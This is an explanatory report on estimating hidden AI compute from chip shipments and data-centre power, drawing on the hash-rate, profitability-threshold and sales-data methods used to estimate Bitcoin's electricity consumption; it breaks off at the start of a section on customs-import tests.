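# Estimating hidden AI compute from chip shipments and data-centre energy, with methods from Bitcoin mining

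## What an estimate of hidden AI compute has to measure

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models need. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The number of accelerators a company can use, and for how long, limits how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Few companies publish these figures, so researchers estimate them from chip sales, factory output, power ratings and the size of data centres. Researchers similarly estimate Bitcoin's electricity use from the network's public hash rate, the total number of guesses per second that miners make at Bitcoin's puzzle.

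When a developer doesn't disclose the hardware behind a new model, how much an outsider can infer depends on the company. OpenAI has put the power capacity of its computing at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. No other leading developer has given such a series, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, cloud customers and other products.

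Neither range gives the amount of computing that went into any one model. That is a separate quantity, and it needs separate evidence.

### Four quantities

An estimate starts with the number of chips produced. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts usually add up that power instead of counting units. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The two figures match by coincidence, because the total includes both chips weaker than an H100 and chips more than twice as strong.

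The compute stock is the capacity of all accelerators in existence at a given date. The operating stock is smaller because it leaves out accelerators that have not yet been installed. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

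The owner and the user of an operating chip are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, but it says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own servers, and whether that compute counts as OpenAI's depends on the definition used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that it could equal up to roughly 25% of what OpenAI uses directly.

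The third quantity is electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. Energy analysts often want the total energy used over a year instead. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates that AI systems built in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, or 46 to 82 terawatt-hours over the whole of 2025.

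The last quantity to measure is a model's training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Recent leading models take around 10^26 FLOP, according to Ostrovsky. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26, according to Epoch AI.

A final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Before it, developers spend compute on experiments and on models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives central estimates for the final runs' share of research compute that are below 25% for OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs, took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. An outsider therefore cannot reliably work out a developer's total compute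 from the size of one training run, or the size of a run from the total.

### Capacity and accumulated use

The quantities above use two kinds of unit. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and watts measure capacity, which is how much computing the hardware can do, or how much power it can draw, at a given moment. FLOP and watt-hours measure total use over a period of time.

Take 1,000 H100s. Nvidia rates each at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and at up to 700 watts.

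- Their capacity is 9.89×10^17 FLOP/s and 0.7 megawatts.
- If they ran at exactly those ratings for 30 days, they would perform about 2.6×10^24 FLOP and use 504 megawatt-hours.
- At the same speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them a little over three years. It would take 100,000 such chips less than 12 days.

Real chips run below their rated speed, so real runs take longer. A developer can still do the same run with fewer chips over more days, so an outsider can infer little about any one run from capacity alone. At full rated speed for 8-bit numbers, OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could perform 5×10^26 FLOP in under two days. This upper limit on compute is too loose to show whether OpenAI's next model took 10^26 FLOP or fifty times as much.

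### What an H100-equivalent is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, computes H100e by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Each of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about 0.66 H100e.

The number of bits matters because a chip works faster on less precise numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit numbers are now widely used in inference and in the largest developers' training. Older estimates often use 16 bits, so anyone converting H100e back to FLOP/s has to know which precision the estimate used.

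Nvidia's product page lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Those speeds assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros that sit in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity the speeds halve, according to *H100*, a page on the chip from Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing centre. The figure 1,979 is therefore both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, and taking it from the wrong row can double or halve an estimate. H100e uses the speeds without sparsity, which engineers call dense.

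For most chips, the choice of precision hardly changes the ratio to an H100, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of both. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is an exception. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion dense FLOP/s at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, which is equivalent to 4.0 and 8.8 H100e respectively. A planned Japanese data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs would therefore count as about 111,000 H100e at 16 bits or about 243,000 at 8 bits. Rubin chips had only recently begun shipping in late 2026, so the choice of precision has barely affected estimates of the existing stock, but it will matter more as they spread.

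H100e also measures only arithmetic, but how fast a chip serves a model to users depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well. By one measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is a fair measure of the size of training runs but a considerably rougher guide to how many users a company can serve.

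### Which watts, and which utilisation

Power figures also need labels to show what they cover. A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's rating for the most it will draw over a sustained period. IT power is what all the computing equipment draws, including the rest of each server and the network. A data centre's total power adds cooling and other building loads, and the ratio of that total to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice the combined TDP of its chips.

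OpenAI gave a figure of 1.9 GW but did not specify whether it meant IT power or the power of whole buildings. Epoch AI's main estimate, which gives 90% weight to IT power, is about 1.7 million H100e. If the figure is for whole buildings, the estimate drops to just over 1 million. Epoch AI considers that surprisingly low and takes it as a reason to favour the IT power reading.

The word "utilisation" causes confusion because people use it for three different ratios. One is the share of time a chip is busy. Another is power utilisation, the average power drawn divided by the rated power. The third is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the useful FLOP/s that a training run achieves divided by the chips' rated FLOP/s.

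These measures of utilisation differ because a chip can be busy, and draw substantial power, while it waits for data from memory or another chip. In an invented example, a month-long training job on H100s runs for 90% of the hours, and restarts after faults take up the rest. Each chip draws an average of 490 of its 700 watts, a power utilisation of 70%. It delivers 346 trillion useful FLOP/s out of a rated 989 trillion, an MFU of 35%. All three percentages are correct, but an analyst who used the 70% to calculate training compute would get double the true answer.

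De Vries-Gao applies a "utilization rate" for AI workloads without defining it. He multiplies it by rated power, so it must be power utilisation, which is not a suitable utilisation rate for estimating FLOP.

### What companies disclose, and who wants the rest

In 2022, Google researchers reported that machine learning made up 10–15% of the company's total energy use from 2019 to 2021. Such figures would settle much of the question, but no other big technology company gave one, de Vries-Gao writes. Google has since stopped publishing them, describing the distinction between AI and other work as "not meaningful". The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose the energy they use for training but not for inference, which accounted for most of the electricity that Google's AI used from 2019 to 2021.

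Chip sellers reveal somewhat more. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that through October 2025, excluding China, it shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of processor silicon and Huang counted each piece as a GPU, so Epoch AI puts the Blackwell figure at 3 million. Amazon has given a total for Trainium2, but Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has made.

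Data centres are harder to hide than chip sales, and Epoch AI also estimates the power and computing capacity of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Less information is available about particular models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, which anyone can download, and found that few of their developers name the hardware they used for training.

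Several groups want better estimates, but of different quantities. Forecasters care about how fast capacity grows, since they expect larger training runs to produce more capable models. The date of an estimate matters a great deal to them because the capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gives much of its data in H100 equivalents (H100e).

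Energy planners need estimates in watts, preferably by place and year. According to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* (2025), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have complained that technology companies, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for reasonable projections. Figures for past years are also uncertain. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* compares two sets of estimates of data centres' electricity demand for 2020 to 2025, and they do not match.

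Governments may also use these estimates, as may anyone who has to verify a future agreement about AI. Some rules already apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses using public information about compute to estimate what a company or country can build, alongside compulsory reporting and an international register of chips. Verification is the most demanding use of the four quantities, because an inspector wants to know whether a particular cluster exists and what it has been used for, whereas a planner can tolerate a 30% error in a national total.

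### The chain of conversions

To get from factory output to a trained model, an estimator goes through five steps.

1. Production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins processor and memory chips in one package by a process known as CoWoS, and nearly all high-end accelerators go through it. Packaging capacity, multiplied by the number of accelerators that each wafer yields, gives an upper limit on output.
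2. Sales. Revenue divided by average price gives the number of chips sold, which is a check on the first step. The division is harder for custom accelerators, those designed by or for one company mainly for its own data centres, because they have no ordinary market price.
3. Operation. Take the chips sold up to a date one deployment lag ago, and remove any that their owners have retired.
4. Power. Multiply the operating chips by their TDP, by an allowance for the rest of the server and network, and by power utilisation. The result is average IT power. Multiplying by PUE gives the draw of the whole site, and multiplying again by hours gives energy.
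5. Training. Multiply the number of chips on a run by their rated FLOP/s, by MFU and by the length of the run in seconds.

An estimator can start at any step in the chain and work in either direction. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from disclosed power at step four and works back to chips, assuming that the chips added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. The fifth step is the hardest to estimate from outside because it depends on how many chips the developer assigned to the run and for how many days, and neither number can be derived from the first four steps.

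## How Bitcoin's electricity use is estimated

Bitcoin keeps a record of payments without a bank. Miners run computers that compete to add the next block, a batch of transactions, to this record. To win, a miner must find a number that gives a result below a set target when the computer scrambles it together with the block's data. Nobody can work out the number in advance, so the machines guess trillions of times a second. Each guess is called a hash. The winner receives new bitcoins (3.125 per block in 2026) and the fees on the block's transactions. Miners started on home computers in 2009 and moved to graphics cards the next year. Since 2013 they have switched to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that can only mine, as Neumueller recounts in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (2023).

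There is no register of Bitcoin mining machines, but anyone can calculate how many guesses they make per second because the odds of a correct guess are public.

### From puzzle difficulty to hash rate

Bitcoin's software expresses those odds as a difficulty. At difficulty D, a guess wins on average once in D × 2^32 tries, where 2^32 is about 4.3 billion. An outsider can then work back from blocks to guesses, much as one could work back from a lottery's winners to its ticket sales. If one ticket in a million wins and 144 people win in a day, players bought about 144 million tickets. For Bitcoin the calculation is:

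hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ average seconds per block

Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty to bring the average time between blocks back to ten minutes. The difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At one block every 600 seconds, this difficulty corresponds to 1.0386×10^21 guesses per second, or 1,038.6 million terahashes per second (TH/s).

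Ten minutes is only a target, so an estimate should use actual block times where possible. In the two weeks before that reset, the difficulty was 134.82 trillion and a block arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average. Assuming ten minutes gives a hashrate of 965 million TH/s, about 7% below the 1,038 million calculated from the actual times.

Estimates based on block counts are somewhat noisy because blocks arrive at random, every ten minutes on average. On 26 November 2026 the network went 98 minutes without a block, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Chance alone produces two or three gaps of that length in a year, even if no machines stop. A normal day has 144 blocks, give or take 12, so an estimate from one day's blocks has a typical error of about 8%. Over a week the error falls to about 3%.

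### From hash rate to watts

The next step is to calculate the energy per guess. Marc Bevand, who founded a mining-hardware company and writes as mrb, gives figures for the first Antminer S9s in *Electricity consumption of Bitcoin*. These machines, which the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain released in June 2016, made 14 trillion guesses a second and drew 1,375 watts. A watt is a joule per second, so they used 98 joules per trillion guesses, or 98 joules per terahash (J/TH). A lower figure means a more efficient machine.

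The power of the whole network is then:

power = hash rate × J/TH × PUE

The first two factors give the machines' power draw in watts, and PUE adds cooling and other losses at the site. At the hash rate of late November 2026, each joule per terahash adds 1.04 gigawatts. If the average machine used 20 J/TH instead of 15, the network would draw about 5 GW more before cooling. Analysts multiply gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours (TWh) per year, assuming constant power.

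The hash rate is known to within a few per cent. Nobody can observe the average J/TH because miners don't report which machines they run, so most of the work in any estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use goes into narrowing the range of plausible values for that average.

### The profitability threshold

The best-known estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance updates daily. It starts from a list of more than 100 ASIC models and the energy each uses in joules per terahash (J/TH). The researchers have adjusted these figures with experts' help because manufacturers tend to advertise best-case values. To decide which models could plausibly be running, they assume that miners only run machines that earn at least as much as their electricity costs. The centre's *Methodology* credits the approach to mrb.

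Three quantities determine the cut-off: what miners earn per guess, how much electricity a machine uses per guess, and the price of electricity. The Cambridge researchers assume a price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) everywhere and at all times, a figure they base on conversations with miners. The calculation below uses the numbers for 27 November 2026.

1. A miner with 1,000 TH/s could expect 0.00043594 bitcoins a day, fees included. At that day's price of $59,864, this was worth $26.10, or 2.61 cents for each TH/s.
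2. A machine that uses η joules per terahash draws η watts for each TH/s. Over a day that comes to 0.024 × η kWh, which costs 0.12 × η cents.
3. Income equals cost when 0.12 × η = 2.61, so the threshold is about 21.7 J/TH.

In general form, with R for all miners' income in dollars per day, H for the hash rate in TH/s and P for the price per kWh:

threshold = (R × 3,600,000) ÷ (86,400 × H × P)

The 3,600,000 converts kilowatt-hours to joules, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An Antminer S9 at 98 J/TH would have earned about 37 cents that day and used $1.65 of electricity. In February 2017, by mrb's calculation, the threshold was 560 J/TH, and the S9 was well below it. Far more computing power now competes for each block, and each block produces a quarter as many new bitcoins as it did then.

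The profitability threshold can also change quickly without any change in the machines. Bitcoin's price fell from $81,287 to $59,864 between 29 October and 27 November 2026. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that miners' daily income had dropped below $20 per 1,000 TH/s by 6 December. That puts the threshold under 16.7 J/TH, a fall of almost a quarter in nine days. Miners rarely react that fast, so the Cambridge researchers use a 14-day moving average of the threshold. If no machine on their list is profitable, they keep using the last set that was profitable.

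The assumed price of electricity affects the estimate as much as the price of Bitcoin does. The threshold for 27 November would have been 27.2 J/TH at $0.04 per kWh and 18.1 J/TH at $0.06. Visitors to the index's website can change the assumed electricity price and see how the estimate changes.

### Three cases from one list

The threshold gives a set of machines that could be running. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance turns that set into three estimates.

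- The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine on the list and that sites have almost no overhead, with a PUE of 1.01.
- The upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient machine that still makes money, with a PUE of 1.20.
- The best guess uses a weighted average of all the profitable machines, with a PUE of 1.10.

Each machine's weight in the average starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 for each year since its deployment, so the machine drops out after five years. This schedule comes from the accounts of listed mining companies, which commonly write off their machines in equal steps over five years. A machine counts as deployed two months after its release, to allow for shipping and installation.

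An example with five invented machines shows how this works at the threshold of 21.7 J/TH.

| Machine | J/TH | Years since deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | less than 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 15 | 1 to 2 | 0.8 |
| C | 18 | 2 to 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 21 | 3 to 4 | 0.4 |
| E | 29 | 4 to 5 | none (unprofitable) |

The weights are shares of the hash rate, not of the number of machines, so the average is (12 × 1.0 + 15 × 0.8 + 18 × 0.6 + 21 × 0.4) ÷ 2.8, or 15.4 J/TH. Multiplying this by the real hash rate of 1,038.6 million TH/s gives the power.

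| Case | J/TH | PUE | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 12 | 1.01 | 12.6 GW |
| Best guess | 15.4 | 1.10 | 17.6 GW |
| Upper bound | 21 | 1.20 | 26.2 GW |

The upper bound is about twice the lower one and higher than miners could afford. At $0.05 per kWh, their whole income on 27 November would have paid for 22.6 GW. The upper bound exceeds this because the Cambridge threshold leaves out cooling, and the researchers then add 20% for overhead to the power use of machines that may only just break even without it. They describe both bounds as hypothetical.

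If a fall in Bitcoin's price lowered the threshold in this example to just below 16.7 J/TH, machines C and D would drop out and the average would fall to 13.3 J/TH. At an unchanged hash rate, the best guess would then fall by 14% to 15.2 GW. But if miners had actually switched off C and D, the hash rate would have fallen too, unless other machines replaced them. When the hash rate holds steady after a price fall, it is more likely that some owners pay less than $0.05 per kWh or are temporarily running at a loss, in which case the model understates consumption.

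The method has changed several times since the index launched in July 2019. At first it assigned every profitable model an equal share of the hash rate. In May 2022 the researchers restricted the list to three manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, and excluded models more than five years old, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log*. They estimate that these companies together hold at least 85% of the market. They added the falling weights and the two-month delay in August 2023, after finding that equal weights gave old machines too large a share when mining was very profitable.

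A weight that depends only on age is still a crude proxy for sales, because a model that sold a million units counts the same as one released the same month that sold poorly. The Cambridge researchers would have preferred to use market shares but could not find reliable figures covering several periods.

### Machine shares from stock-market filings

In 2018 three makers of mining machines, Bitmain, Canaan and Ebang, applied to list their shares in Hong Kong, and their applications contained sales data. Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer (2018) used these data in *The Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin* to work out market shares for a single date. They calculated that in November 2018 Bitmain's machines supplied 76% of the network's computing power, and Canaan's and Ebang's 12% each.

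They multiplied each company's share by the J/TH of its machines and added up the results. Their formula also covers machines from unknown makers, which it assumes only just break even, but this part had no effect because the three companies' shares add up to 100%.

To estimate overhead, the researchers sorted miners by size, using live statistics from Slushpool, a reward-sharing group of miners with about 11% of the network's computing power. They gave each size a power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing hardware uses. Large miners made up 65% of the total and had a PUE of 1.09, medium miners 27% with a PUE of 1.15, and small miners 8% with a PUE of 1.12. The weighted average is 1.11. The PUE for large miners came from Google's most efficient data centre, and the one for medium miners came from conversations with German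 companies.

The working paper's main result can be checked from its own inputs.

1. The difficulty was 6,936,230,051,963. Multiplied by 2^32 and divided by 600 seconds, it gives 49.65 million TH/s.
2. The paper's estimate of power is 5,501 megawatts. Dividing by the hash rate gives 110.8 J/TH, overhead included.
3. Dividing by the PUE of 1.11 leaves 99.8 J/TH for the machines themselves.
4. A constant 5,501 megawatts comes to 48.2 TWh over a year.

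An average of about 100 J/TH almost exactly matches the efficiency of the Antminer S9, by far the most common machine at the time. The paper's range for the year is 35.0 to 72.7 TWh. At that hash rate, the lower limit corresponds to about 80 J/TH and the upper limit, at which miners would spend all their income on electricity, to about 167 J/TH.

The 2019 journal version of the paper by Stoll and colleagues gives 45.8 TWh instead of 48.2, a reduction of 5%. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Bitcoin energy use* also gives 45.8 TWh, but the Cambridge researchers list the same paper at 48.5. Anyone who quotes the paper should therefore name the version.

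The IEA separately estimated about 45 TWh for 2018 and noted that this agrees well with the result from Stoll and colleagues. The totals are close because two differences in method happen to cancel out. The IEA assumed that all miners used machines as efficient as the S9, which gave 31 TWh for the calendar year, and then added 42% for cooling and other loads, based on data from Chinese sites. At 100 J/TH, 31 TWh implies an average hash rate of about 35 million TH/s. Stoll and colleagues used the November rate, which was 40% higher, but added only 11% for overhead.

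### Starting from miners' income

The website Digiconomist instead estimates Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' income. Its founder is Alex de Vries-Gao, who later made the estimate of AI's power demand in the previous section. He argues that nobody can know which machines are running, and that lists of machines miss breakdowns, hot climates and cooling costs. He reasons that miners compete until their costs approach their income, and since electricity is a large part of those costs, income should indicate how much electricity they can buy.

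yearly electricity = yearly income × share spent on electricity ÷ price per kWh

In April 2024, Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* estimated miners' income at $23.09 billion a year and the share spent on electricity at 36.28%. That is $8.38 billion a year, enough to buy 167.55 TWh at $0.05 per kWh.

The hash rate doesn't appear in this formula, but simple algebra connects the formula to the others. If miners spent all their income on electricity, their electricity use would equal the hash rate multiplied by the profitability threshold. By assuming a share of 36%, De Vries-Gao therefore implicitly assumes that the average machine, cooling included, uses 36% of the threshold.

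According to mrb in *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, Digiconomist first assumed that miners spent 100% of their income on electricity, then 65%, and from about April 2017, 60%. He calculated that electricity costs had been between 6.3% and 38.6% of income for various machines over their lifetimes up to March 2018, with 12.3% for the S9. On that basis, he judged that Digiconomist's estimate of 40 TWh a year for January 2018 was about 2.2 times too high.

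His figures come from a boom, when Bitcoin's rising price kept electricity's share of miners' income low, so they can't serve as a general rule either. At the prices of 27 November 2026, miners would spend more than half their income on electricity even if every machine on the network ran at 12 J/TH. They were then earning about $9.9 billion a year. Applying Digiconomist's 2024 figure for electricity's share of income gives an estimate of 72 TWh a year, while its 2017 figure gives 119 TWh. Neither share stays valid for long, because the true share changes with Bitcoin's price, the hash rate and the age of the machines.

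Changes in Bitcoin's price can also distort the estimate. The price fell by 26% in the four weeks to 27 November 2026, while the average hash rate rose by about 8% from one two-week period to the next. An estimate based on current income would have shown a steep fall in electricity use even though the machines were doing more work. De Vries-Gao smooths the price to avoid this, but the result then depends on how long a period he averages over. According to mrb, he lengthened it from 60 days to 439 between May 2017 and March 2018, which roughly halved the estimate. The index didn't change for several months in 2018, and it stopped changing again from July 2019.

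De Vries-Gao replied to some of this criticism in the comments on mrb's blog, writing that the index assumes the network as a whole roughly breaks even, which still allows owners of new machines to profit. This assumption is reasonable over several years, because competition pushes the industry towards breaking even. It is weak for daily estimates, because building a mine takes months and the price of bitcoin can halve in the meantime. Miners' income is better used to set an upper limit on electricity use, as both Stoll and colleagues and the Cambridge researchers do.

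### What the sales figures contribute

Stoll and colleagues used chip sales data from manufacturers' filings only to find the average joules per terahash (J/TH). They took the total amount of computing from the public hash rate, which does not depend on those filings.

Suppose Bitmain had secretly built a quarter more machines than its filing implied and put them all to work. The hash rate would already include them. Bitmain's true share would be about 80% instead of 76%, and if its machines differed from its rivals' by 20% in efficiency, the network's average efficiency would shift by less than 1%. An analyst who had to add up machines from sales records would miss all the secret ones, which would be 16% of the network. Analysts estimating AI computing have the same problem, because they have to work out the total from the chips.

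In 2017, production figures from the chip maker Canaan improved an estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use. To get an upper bound for February of that year, when the hash rate was 3.25 million TH/s, mrb assumed that miners had always bought the least efficient machine on the market that was still profitable. For much of 2016, that machine used Canaan's A3218 chip. Canaan then told him that it had made about 1,100 wafers with some 3,650 chips on each, and that each chip made 47.5 billion guesses a second. All of these chips together would provide 191,000 TH/s, or 6% of the network's hash rate, so the rest had to come from more efficient machines.

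With this information he lowered his upper bound by only 10%, from 861 to 774 megawatts. His lower bound of 325 megawatts and the hash rate did not change. Analysts now use the same calculation from wafers to computing power for AI chips.

The growth in estimated power use over time also comes mostly from the hash rate, the network's total computing power. Stoll and colleagues estimate that the network drew 1,727 megawatts at the end of 2017 and 5,501 in November 2018, a 3.2-fold rise in a year when the hash rate also more than tripled.

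The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls its method "hybrid top-down". It is top-down because it starts with a measured total for the whole network, and hybrid because it then uses the specifications of individual machines to convert that total into watts. A bottom-up estimate would instead count the machines and add up their power.

### The assumptions

The estimates based on the hash rate depend on five assumptions.

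1. **The total work is observable.** Difficulty and block times are public, and a miner can't earn rewards without affecting them. AI has no public count of this kind.
2. **There are few kinds of machine, and their efficiency is published.** This holds for most of the market, but settings matter. One chip that the manufacturer Bitfury launched in 2016 used anywhere from 60 to 130 J/TH, depending on whether its owner favoured efficiency or speed. Manufacturers may also mine with new models before they sell them. The hash rate includes the guesses from such machines, but the Cambridge list can't include their efficiency.
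3. **The machines do only one job.** An ASIC can't do anything except guess, so all of its electricity counts as mining. A guess is also the same amount of work on every machine, which is why one number, J/TH, is enough to compare them.
4. **The machines run continuously.** Stoll and colleagues assume this because most machines could cover their electricity costs around the clock, and because the mix of large and small miners at Slushpool hardly changed during the month. An estimate of power at one moment doesn't need the assumption, since a machine that is off adds neither guesses nor watts. A yearly figure does need the total to stay steady. Difficulty fell from a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026), so a yearly figure based on the October peak would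 be 25% higher than one based on the June low, even with identical machines.
5. **Owners switch off machines that lose money.** They do so at least in part. The hash rate in late November 2026 was about 8% lower than a year before, and the analysis company Glassnode attributes the fall to low prices and the shutdown of less efficient machines, as 品傳媒 reports. But the cut-off differs from owner to owner. Some of the miners who contacted Stoll and colleagues were students who paid nothing for their electricity, and for them no machine is ever too inefficient to run. A machine that has stopped can also come back. Bitmain's Antminer S5 first failed to cover its electricity costs in October 2016, at $0.05 per kWh, and became profitable again in the second half of 2017 when Bitcoin's price rose faster than the difficulty.

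## How accurate the Bitcoin estimates have been

Nobody has metered the whole Bitcoin network's electricity use, so researchers can only compare estimates with each other and with partial evidence such as sales records, customs data and surveys of miners. Nearly all the estimates use the same public hash rate, so these comparisons mostly test the other main input, the average energy per guess.

### The spread in 2018

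Estimates of Bitcoin's power use for 2018 ranged from 2.6 to 12.1 GW. Stoll and colleagues listed their own figure of 5.5 GW for November beside four others, from de Vries-Gao, Krause, McCook and Digiconomist. They blamed the disagreement on vague estimates of power use based on little data.

The estimates also differ partly because they are for different months of a year in which the network's power draw more than tripled. The table compares each of the other estimates with a path of steady growth between Stoll and colleagues' figures of 1.7 GW at the end of 2017 and 5.5 GW in November 2018.

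| Estimate | Month in 2018 | GW | Steady growth, GW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries-Gao | March | 2.55 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Krause | June | 3.44 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| McCook | July | 12.08 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Digiconomist | November | 7.74 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

The dates explain the two lowest figures almost completely, but they can't explain McCook's 12.08 GW. Even at November's hash rate, which was higher than July's, that much power would mean an average of 243 J/TH including cooling, about two and a half times what an Antminer S9 used.

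At $0.05 per kWh, the electricity use Digiconomist estimated for November would have cost miners 93% of their income. Its index smooths Bitcoin's price, so it reacts late when the price falls, as it did in late 2018. Estimates from two regularly used methods differed by 41% for a single month.

### The 2023 revision

The Cambridge index at first assumed that every profitable model of mining machine supplied an equal share of the hash rate, yet its estimates were very close to those of Stoll and colleagues, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. This assumption caused little error as long as new machines improved quickly, because old models soon became unprofitable and dropped out of the calculation.

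This method stopped working in 2021. Machines had been improving more slowly since 2020, and mining became so profitable that many old machines passed the model's profitability test again, so the model assigned them a large share of the hash rate. Neumueller's review found that the same error had occurred in December 2017, when a jump in profits led the model to include many Antminer S1s and S3s from 2013 and 2014. Giving each type of machine an equal share of the hash rate also implies huge numbers of old machines, since it takes about twelve S9s at 11.5 TH/s to match one S19 XP at 140 TH/s.

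Actual miners had good reason to do the opposite. China banned mining in 2021, sites elsewhere ran short of space, and some new machines sat in warehouses. An owner with limited space will fill it with the best machines available.

When the Cambridge researchers switched to age-based weights in August 2023, they also recalculated earlier years.

| Period | Old estimate, TWh | Revised estimate, TWh | Change |
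|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104.0 | 89.0 | −14% |
| 2022 | 105.3 | 95.5 | −9% |
| 2023 to mid-August | 75.7 | 70.4 | −7% |

Estimates for the years before 2021 hardly changed. For 2021, the revision lowered the machines' average energy use from 74.2 to 63.6 joules per terahash. That is a 14% reduction, the same as the reduction in the overall estimate, so the mix of machines accounts for the whole correction.

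The revised model's estimate may still be too high for that year. In the model, the average machine's efficiency worsens from about 50 J/TH in October 2020 to nearly 70 in February 2021. That could only have happened if owners had switched a great many old machines back on within four months.

### Canaan's sales records

Neumueller's main evidence on the age of machines came from Canaan, which publishes how much hash rate it sells in each product series. He sorted Canaan's sales from 2017 to 2021 by the age of each model at the end of 2021, then compared the result with both versions of the index.

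| Age of model | Canaan's sales | Old index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 44.8% | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| 1 to 2 years | 12.4% | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| 2 to 3 years | 19.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.8% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 to 5 years | about 5% | 13.5% | about 5% |

The revised index agrees well with Canaan's figures for machines more than three years old, where the old index was far too high. For the newest machines, its estimated share is still less than half of Canaan's. Neumueller chose to be cautious here because Canaan accounts for under a fifth of worldwide sales and its sales record is uneven. Its 2020 series sold badly and customers kept buying the previous one, while Bitmain's machines from the same period appear to have sold well.

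Sales also don't show exactly which machines are running. A machine sold in December 2021 was probably still in transit at the end of the month, so sales overstate the share of new models. Neumueller also had to assume that everything sold since 2017 still worked, which overstates the share of old ones. He repeated the comparison for 2022 but found it harder to interpret, because with electricity at $0.05 per kWh, almost none of Canaan's machines over two years old made money that year.

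### The import test

Neumueller also tried to reproduce the growth of the hash rate from customs records, to see whether new machines could account for it. His calculation is the closest Bitcoin precedent for counting AI chips, because it estimates computing power from shipments and then compares the result with a known total.

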